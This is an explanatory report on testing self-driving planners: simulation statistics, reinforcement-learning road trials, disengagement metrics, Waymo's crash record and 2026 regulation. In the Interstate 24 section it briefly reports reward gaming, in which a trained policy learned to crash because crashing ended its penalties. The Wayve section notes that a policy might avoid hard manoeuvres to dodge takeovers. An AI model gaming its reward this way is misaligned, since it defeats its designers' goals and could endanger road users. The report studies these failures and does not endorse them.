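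For the track tests, the researchers used a real Lincoln saloon running Autoware, an open-source driving system with a conventional planner. The car drove among virtual vehicles. A radio link sent their positions to the car and the car's position back to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The planner took the virtual vehicles' positions directly from the radio messages, so the test did not cover errors in detecting other vehicles.

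The speed-ups on the tracks are also less impressive than they look. A track test with the realistic traffic models would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the team switched to simpler models, randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the lane-changing rule MOBIL. The numbers of tests in the table imply about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the motorway track and 1.4 on the urban one. If one test is one lap of the 4 km motorway circuit, the motorway figure means one crash every 3.3 million km, about four times as far as average US drivers go between crashes. This rate applies only to driving among simplified virtual cars on one empty circuit, and nobody drove the 25 million laps that could confirm it.

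### Errors in the traffic model

Feng's team describes the estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic. The team also writes that results in this traffic can represent real-world safety, because the models come from recorded driving. The second claim depends on how well the models reproduce rare behaviour.

In the cut-in example, the testers assumed that a sharp cut-in happens once in 10,000 tests. If the true frequency on the road is once in 1,000, the planner crashes ten times as often as they estimate. More tests would not reveal the error, because every weight is calculated from the same wrong frequency.

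The 3/n rule also applies to the recordings. If a dangerous manoeuvre never appears in 1 million km of recorded driving, it could still occur up to three times per million km on the road. That is a large uncertainty for a car that should crash less than once in 829,000 km. The ordinary behaviour of surrounding cars also affects the results, since the self-play policy in BehaviorBench caused far more collisions among human-like cars than among its own copies. The Michigan study varied only the vehicles and the road layout, not factors such as weather.

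### Adversarial tests

Many tests look for failures without estimating how often they would happen. Feng's team also built a test of this kind to compare the training methods. PPO controls the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and earns 20 points for every crash. In one result, a vehicle cuts in ahead, a second moves across from behind and a third accelerates, boxing the car in. Engineers can study how the planner responds, but they can't tell from the test whether this would happen once a year or once in a million years. Without the natural probability of each event, they can't calculate the weights needed to correct the crash count.

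*SimFusion* (2026), one such search, switches between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The simple simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures. The search found 17% more failures in Autoware and 22% more in FrenetiX, another driving system, when it chose the simulator based on what it had learned instead of at random. These gains measure the search's efficiency. A failure count can't serve as a crash rate, because a better search finds more failures in the same car.

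Nor does finding more faults always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. They compare random testing with directed testing, which gives every type of situation the same number of tests. Which one works better depends on where the fault lies. Consider a fault that causes a crash in one scene out of 10,000, always in the same one of 100 types, and a budget of 1,000 tests:

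| Share of real driving | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that directed tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| The type makes up 0.1% of scenes | 10% | 65% |
| The type makes up 20% of scenes | 10% | 0.5% |

Directed tests are good at finding faults in rare situations where the car fails often, but random tests are better at finding faults that only occasionally cause failures in common situations.

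### Combining simulated and real trials

Testers can check a simulator against the road by comparing how often the same car fails in each. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenes (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these samples give only 83%. After the testers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenes (2.9%) and passes. The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenes and get a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

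That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The test allowed a difference of 2 points, so the rate on the road could still be from about 1% to 5%. The method is also unreliable for rare events. If neither the 500 road scenes nor the simulated ones contain a crash, the simulator passes, but by the 3/n rule the car could still crash in 0.6% of road scenes. Zhao's team warns that a bad simulator can pass in this way when the sample is small, and that confidence in a simulator also has to come from evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it.

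Other methods use simulation to make road data go further. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, most of them at Nvidia, rebuilt real drives in a simulator, so that each real measurement $F$ has a simulated counterpart $G$. They then ran $k$ further simulations without a real counterpart, with results $G'$. Their estimate of the real average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

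where $\beta$ reflects how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. Suppose the car keeps an average of 11 m from other vehicles in the simulated copies of the real drives, but only 10 m in the larger set of simulations. The real drives were probably easier than usual, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula lowers the real average by 1 m.

For the closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the same formula brought almost no benefit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robot policies.

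These methods work for averages of things that happen on every drive. If none of the 138 real drives includes a crash, there is no correlation to measure, so $\beta$ is zero and the formula gives a crash rate of zero whatever happens in the simulator. Luo and colleagues list the focus on averages as a limitation, along with the assumption that the drives are a fair sample of the conditions the car will face. Developers, however, often collect drives because they are unusual or dangerous.

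In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) observe that importance sampling and this kind of correction work best when the simulator closely matches reality. They propose predicting each real trial with many deliberately varied simulators, and giving more weight to trials where the predictions offer a clear advantage. The method still needs real trials, and they tested it on walking robots and robot arms, not cars.

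*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* concludes that existing methods let testers use imperfect simulators under stated assumptions, but don't provide a general confidence score for a simulated result. A simulator that produces crashes that would never happen on a road wastes engineers' time, but one that misses crashes that would happen can let an unsafe car pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison after the cars enter service, when they have driven far enough on real roads to encounter some of the rare events.

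## Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on real roads

Few planners trained by reinforcement learning are ever tested outside simulation. *DTCCL* (2025), a paper on self-driving buses, notes that most learned planners rely on fixed datasets or train only in simulation. In the best-documented road trials, the policy handled only a narrow task, such as staying in lane on an empty road or choosing a cruise-control speed, and people or conventional software handled the rest of the driving.

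### Learning to follow a lane in 15 minutes

In 2018, researchers at the British company Wayve trained a policy on a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to drive a real car. The policy had to follow a lane along 250 m of private road at no more than 10 km/h. Its inputs were the image from one camera, the car's speed and the steering angle, and its outputs were a steering angle and a target speed.

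The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the policy earned more by driving further between takeovers. Training worked like this:

1. The car drove with random noise added to the policy's actions, so that it tried different ones.
2. When it left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over.
3. While the driver steered back to the middle of the lane, the onboard computer updated the policy 250 times, which took about 25 seconds.
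4. The team repeated this until the results of separate test drives, without the noise, stopped improving.

One version learned from the raw camera image. Another used a network that compressed each image into a short list of numbers.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
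| Learned, raw image | 35 | 299 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned, compressed image | 11 | 196 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The result shows that a car can learn a simple task from very little real driving, but it provides almost no evidence about reliability. These are the best results for each version, on the same road the car trained on. By the 3/n rule, 250 m without a takeover is compatible with an average of one takeover every 83 m. The policy also learned nothing about traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver could cancel the episode and restore the network to its earlier state.

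Kendall and colleagues point out that a policy that learns from takeovers has less to learn from as it improves, because takeovers become rarer. The policy might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, because they make a takeover more likely.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest trial took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a research consortium called CIRCLES tested several speed controllers there over five morning rush hours in the week of 14 November 2022. Some controllers were built from mathematical models and others with AI. The consortium aimed to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up for no visible reason.

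*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned policy, which ran on 100 Nissan Rogues. The automation controlled only speed, and a human driver steered. The drivers repeatedly drove one of two routes, each about 11 km one way. The policy changed two settings of the car's factory-fitted cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and the cruise control operated the brakes and accelerator. The policy's inputs included the car's speed and target speeds from a central server, which used traffic data about three minutes old, but not the distance to the car ahead.

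The team trained the policy with PPO in a one-lane simulator. A lead car repeated a recorded drive on Interstate 24, the policy's car followed it, and 24 cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) came behind. The first reward only subtracted points, for fuel use and acceleration, and the policy learned to crash because crashing stopped the penalties. The second added a point for every time step, but the crashes continued. The third also counted the fuel used by the cars behind and covered a longer period. The crashes stopped, but the car kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth added a small penalty for large gaps.

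The next table shows simulated fuel economy in miles per US gallon when the policy controlled 4% of the cars. The ranges cover two versions of the software that computed the target speeds. "Conventional" is the best result from a family of controllers developed without reinforcement learning.

| Simulated traffic | No controlled cars | Learned policy | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 35.0–35.3 |
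| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | 43.2–44.6 |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 | 36.8 | 43.7–43.8 |

The conventional controller's large fuel economy gain in free-flowing traffic came from driving about 15% slower. The learned policy has separate networks for speeds below and above 60 mph (97 km/h) to avoid a similar slowdown. On its own, the low-speed network raised fuel economy to at least 49 in free-flowing traffic, but cut the average speed from 72 to 52 mph or less.

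*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, reports that the road trial saved an estimated 15–20% of energy around the controlled cars. That is a substantial effect for so few cars, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found that a single car with a hand-designed controller also smoothed the surrounding traffic in the same experiment. The energy saving also doesn't measure safety. The cruise control kept the distance to the car ahead, and the human driver was responsible for everything else.

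### Confidence-aware reinforcement learning

A third approach gives the learned policy control only some of the time. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a rule-based policy drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only if the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned one is high.

In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) developed this into a system that learns from data collected while driving, without a long training phase beforehand. They wanted to prevent more training from making the car drive worse, which can happen with ordinary reinforcement learning.

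As an invented example, suppose the default policy has an average return of 10 in some situation. After a few attempts, the learned policy averages 12, but its true average could plausibly be as low as 8, so the default policy keeps control. After many more attempts, the average is still 12, but the lowest plausible value has risen to 11, so the learned policy takes over. Relying on the lowest plausible value can protect a system from a policy that has merely been lucky.

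The team tested the method in simulation and on an experimental car, and demonstrated the car at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The paper reports that the system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage. CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, quotes Cao as saying that performance kept improving as the car drove farther.

This comparison depends on how good the default policy is. If the default would crash once every 50,000 km, a system that only matches it would crash just as often. The default policy also drives whenever confidence is low, so a long drive without a crash may mostly be evidence about the default policy's rules.

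### Road tests and company accounts from 2025 and 2026

In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy under human supervision. Whenever the supervisor takes over, the algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the policy had chosen. A second policy then learns from rewards, and the system switches between the two policies according to its confidence in them. The paper presents road tests in complex traffic as further validation.

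It also gives an upper bound on the expected cumulative probability of failure while a person supervises:

$$V \le \frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma} + K'\gamma\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the supervisor chooses an unsafe action, $\kappa$ is the probability that the supervisor fails to stop an unsafe action by the policy, and $K'$ reflects how much the supervisor tolerates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K' = 1$ and both probabilities at one in 1,000, the bound is 0.21. The guarantee is therefore weak even with a very attentive supervisor, and it covers only supervised driving.

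Companies have begun to describe similar training, but these descriptions do not show how safely the trained vehicles drive. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, explains how the company extended self-play from cars on local streets to heavy lorries on motorways. To create difficult situations, the company might instruct 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time. It says it can simulate millions of miles in an hour on one graphics processor.

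The account is less clear about how the company's driving system, SuperDrive, learns to drive the lorry. In some passages, self-play drivers provide traffic and training examples for SuperDrive, while in others SuperDrive updates its own policy according to what worked. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, and a separate safety layer called Guardrails checks its planned paths.

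PlusAI claims that SuperDrive's safety is "moving beyond human capability". The account gives no crash rate, disengagement rate or distance driven autonomously to support this. Humans drove the 7 million miles, and the millions of miles covered each hour are simulated, so neither figure is a road-test result.

Xiaomi, as mentioned earlier, also chose a planner trained by self-play for its real test cars.

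### Moving a policy from simulator to road

The Interstate 24 trial is the best evidence here that a driving policy trained in simulation can work in real traffic. In an earlier test with four cars, the team replayed the recorded drives in its simulator and found that the simulation differed only slightly from reality. But controlling speed in one lane is much easier to simulate than crossing a junction, and the factory cruise control handled the physical details of braking and accelerating.

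Even so, test drives revealed faults that the simulator had missed. The controller was supposed to work only when the car was heading west. The software inferred direction from changes in GPS position, so when the car was stationary in a jam, small GPS errors could make it appear to be going the wrong way. The team replaced this method with one that compares the car's last ten positions with a map. After drivers complained about the ride, the team also limited the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average.

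The Wayve trial is weaker evidence of transfer from simulation to the road, because the policy started from scratch on the road and only the training settings, such as the amount of noise, came from a simulator.

Other attempts have been less successful. According to *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019), a team that used reinforcement learning at a 2018 contest with small robot cars had trouble moving its policy from simulation to the real vehicle, as did most finalists. The team wasn't sure that reinforcement learning was to blame, but noted that simpler controllers could be calibrated to work quite well.

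Varying the simulator during training can help. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment on a scaled-down roundabout in which adding noise to a policy's inputs and actions during training cut travel time by 5%. The Tartu team, which plans to put its policy on a real car, found that policies needed variation even to move from one simulator to another. Sisask randomly changed each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% without telling the policy. Without these changes, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

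### Safety drivers, rule-based checks and silent running

Developers usually take several precautions when they test a learned planner on real roads. These protect the public, but they also make it hard to tell how safe the planner is by itself.

The simplest precaution is a safety driver who can take over at any moment. Another is a rule that can override the policy. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a different Interstate 24 controller, which the 100 cars didn't use. Their car brakes at 3 m/s² whenever

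$$\frac{h}{v\left(1+\frac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}} \le 6$$

where $h$ is the gap in metres, and $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead in metres per second. (If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the rule doesn't apply.) This is time to collision with the car's own speed slightly exaggerated. If both vehicles are doing 30 m/s with a gap of 25 m, ordinary time to collision is infinite, but this version gives 25/5 = 5 seconds and the car brakes. The rule therefore prevents tailgating as well. In training, the policy lost points whenever the rule was triggered, so that it would not come to rely on it.

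PlusAI's Guardrails layer applies a similar idea to whole paths. The planner proposes several paths, and the layer screens them for collisions and other violations before the lorry follows one. Such a check can only work with what the vehicle detects. If the check uses the same sensor data as the planner and the sensors miss a stationary vehicle, both will treat the lane as clear.

Rule-based checks and safety drivers can greatly reduce the number of crashes on a planner's record. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 km. A rule-based check catches 99% of these, and the safety driver prevents a crash in 90% of the remaining cases. The car then crashes once every 10 million km. A planner that is 100 times as safe, with the same driver but no check, would have the same crash rate. To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know how often the check rejected a path and how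 often the driver intervened. Developers can also compare the planner with and without the check in a simulator, as Lim and colleagues did when they added an emergency-braking rule to Roach.

In silent running, often called *shadow mode*, the new planner receives live data from the car's sensors and plans a path, but a person or an older system drives. Engineers look for cases in which the new plan would have caused a collision or differed sharply from what the car did. This tests the planner on real sensor errors and an ordinary mix of traffic at no extra risk. However, the test is open-loop, meaning the planner's decisions don't affect what happens next. Small steering errors therefore never build up, and if the planner would have pulled out in front of a van, engineers can't tell whether the van would have braked.

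Developers also limit where and when the system may drive. The Interstate 24 controller worked in one direction on one stretch of the highway. A good record there applies to those conditions, so a company that later adds night driving or city streets needs new evidence.

### Why disengagement rates mislead

A *disengagement* occurs when a person takes over driving from the automated system, either by choice or because the system asked. Developers often divide the distance driven by the number of disengagements, and a longer distance per disengagement looks like better driving.

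But people take over for different reasons. Tu, Liu and colleagues' *Autonomous Driving Road Test Risk Scenario Inference Based on Counterfactual Analysis* divides takeovers in Chinese road tests into three groups, according to whether the driver lacked trust in the car, wanted to avoid a hazard or wanted to improve the drive. Only some of these takeovers prevent a crash, and a car's crash rate without its safety driver depends heavily on how many do. A car with one disengagement every 10,000 km would crash about once every million km if one in 100 prevents a crash, and about once every 100,000 km if one in ten does. US drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, which is between the two.

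The disengagement rate also depends on who is supervising and where. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company can improve its rate by moving its cars from city centres to quiet suburbs. The rate may also improve when a driver reacts too late, if the company records the result only as a crash.

When the system itself requests the takeover, the number depends on a setting. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, calculate a risk signal

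$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

from the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat{c}$, and the uncertainty of the prediction, $\hat{\sigma}$. The system hands control to a person or a backup controller when $F$ exceeds a threshold, which is lower in unfamiliar situations. With $\beta = 0.5$, a predicted probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6, the signal is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would cause a takeover and a threshold of 0.5 would not, although the policy is the same. (In the paper's real-world test, the vehicle was a small mobile robot, not a car.)

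A better measure would count only the takeovers that prevented a crash, but that requires knowing what the car would have done without the takeover. Tu's team estimates this by recreating the situations in a simulator that combines CARLA and SUMO, where a model of the automated vehicle trained on road-test data continues driving. The estimate depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces both the car and the people around it.

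## What driverless services must show: crash records and safety cases

A driverless taxi has no safety driver, so nobody has to estimate how many crashes a human prevented by taking over. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that US law doesn't require this and other companies don't do it. Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven, so most of what is known about driverless crash rates comes from Waymo.

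### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists. It was written by Waymo researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 96% fewer at junctions and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

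Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles (437 million km), driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In the table, "expected" is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a separate calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact.

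| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

For serious injuries, the ratio of the two rates is

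$$\frac{3/271.3}{58/271.3} = \frac{0.011}{0.214} \approx 0.05$$

which is a reduction of 95%. Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, and dividing those limits by 58 gives the interval in the table.

The reduction varies a lot between types of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | Expected | Reduction |
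|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones.

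### How Waymo builds the human baseline

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, excluding motorways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. If its cars drove 80% of their miles in a city centre where human drivers had six injury crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs where they had two, the benchmark would be 5.2 crashes per million miles.

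Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at human rates, so the overall result depends heavily on that city's benchmark. In the other four cities combined, the reduction in injury crashes is 73%.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

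The benchmark uses annual average traffic counts, so it does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also does not cover driving in snow or, so far, on motorways.

### Injury severity and fault

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. Its comparison includes all these crashes, whoever caused them. Waymo doesn't publish a count by fault because it considers fault a legal question.

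Severity and fault need separate measures because a car may be blameless in a fatal crash, such as when a speeding driver hits it at a red light. Counting every crash also keeps the company from judging whether its own cars were at fault, whereas Gigaflow's developers made that judgment when they sorted their simulated collisions. The human benchmark includes crashes in which the driver was blameless too, so the comparison is fair. But the result doesn't show how many of the 183 injury crashes a better planner could have avoided.

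Liability claims come closer to measuring responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent car models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

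Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses federal crash reports from all US operators of automated driving systems (ADS). In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. This comparison would make driverless cars look too good if their abrupt braking caused other vehicles to hit them, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

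Towing, a common sign of crash severity, is unreliable for driverless fleets because operators tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The total number of reported crashes is also a poor guide to severity. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

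### Independent checks and criticisms

IIHS, which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

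The results by city are less consistent. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. Both results can be correct, because IIHS also counted minor crashes and covered an earlier period.

Deciding which crashes a person would have reported also takes judgement. Jang had a language model apply a written standard to the crashes IIHS had examined. The model classed 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to 79, the reduction would be 60% instead of 68%.

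A more serious objection is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers. Among crashes serious enough to cause an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

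Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. The airbag argument is good, and a rough calculation also suggests that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes with occupied cars in Jang's data, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the human benchmark.

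For injuries, Waymo is right to reject the objection that 271 million miles (436 million km) is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had, not on their share of national traffic. For deaths, Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistical comparison. By the RAND calculation described earlier, a fleet would need to drive about 440 million km without a death to show that it matches the national rate, and Waymo has only just driven about that far in total.

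The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in research on car safety features, and points out that smaller samples would make the results less precise. But Waymo averages one serious-injury crash every 90 million miles, so a new version could be several times as dangerous as the last for months before anyone could tell from the number of serious crashes.

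Finally, the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, which read only the companies' descriptions, classified seven of these crashes correctly. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end comparison.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past such buses. A defect could make a car pass the bus after first slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

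*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

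On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo. The company says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...* (2026). When no child is crossing, a car can pass a stopped school bus without causing a crash, so the crash rate doesn't show how often this happens. To measure the problem, investigators need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses and how often they passed them.

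### What a safety case contains

A crash record comes too late to justify putting the first driverless car on the road. For that, developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For school buses, a simplified example might look like this:

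| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for a school bus with its stop arm out and stays stopped until the arm folds away |
| Argument | The car detects the arm, the planner treats it as a red light, and engineers review every encounter |
| Evidence | Detection rates from recordings, simulated encounters, track tests with a real bus, and reports from the road |

The words "stays stopped" matter. A simulation that ends once the car has stopped would pass a car with the defect that Reuters describes.

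Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them and checks the evidence before it deploys a system. It then uses the crash record to check whether this process worked.

Simulation can test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because driving sober and within the speed limit is enough to avoid starting many of these conflicts. The study only includes situations in which people crashed, so it can't show whether the system would crash through mistakes that people usually don't make, such as passing a stopped school bus.

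A simulator that accurately reproduces braking on dry roads may still simulate braking on ice inaccurately. The new UN rules therefore require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are, according to the meeting documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria.

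### What regulators ask for at the end of 2026

The UN rules take two legal forms with closely matching technical content. The EU and countries including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States established the first, a Global Technical Regulation, by vote on 24 June 2026. It takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The second, a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

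According to GlobalAutoRegs, both rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, fit a data recorder and report on how their vehicles perform in use. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

That standard differs from Waymo's benchmark, which is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A car could have far fewer crashes than this average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo compares its system with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver when it tests collision avoidance, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive in total.

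In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order gives companies five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly. The order remains in use. NHTSA applied in May 2026 for a three-year renewal of the approval it needs to collect the reports (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026), and the published files already include crashes from August. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

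IIHS argues that this system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless services, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage. NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, so it has to learn about incidents like those with the school buses from complaints, news reports and its own inquiries.

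Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full authorisation scheme does not yet apply.

### Safety cases and reinforcement learning papers

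The planners described in earlier sections come with much narrower evidence than regulators ask for:

| Subject | What the UN rules or US reporting require | What a typical reinforcement learning paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | The whole driving system and the company's safety management | One planner, often with exact positions in place of sensor data |
| Crashes | Reports of real crashes, with injuries and damage | The share of simulated scenes with a collision |
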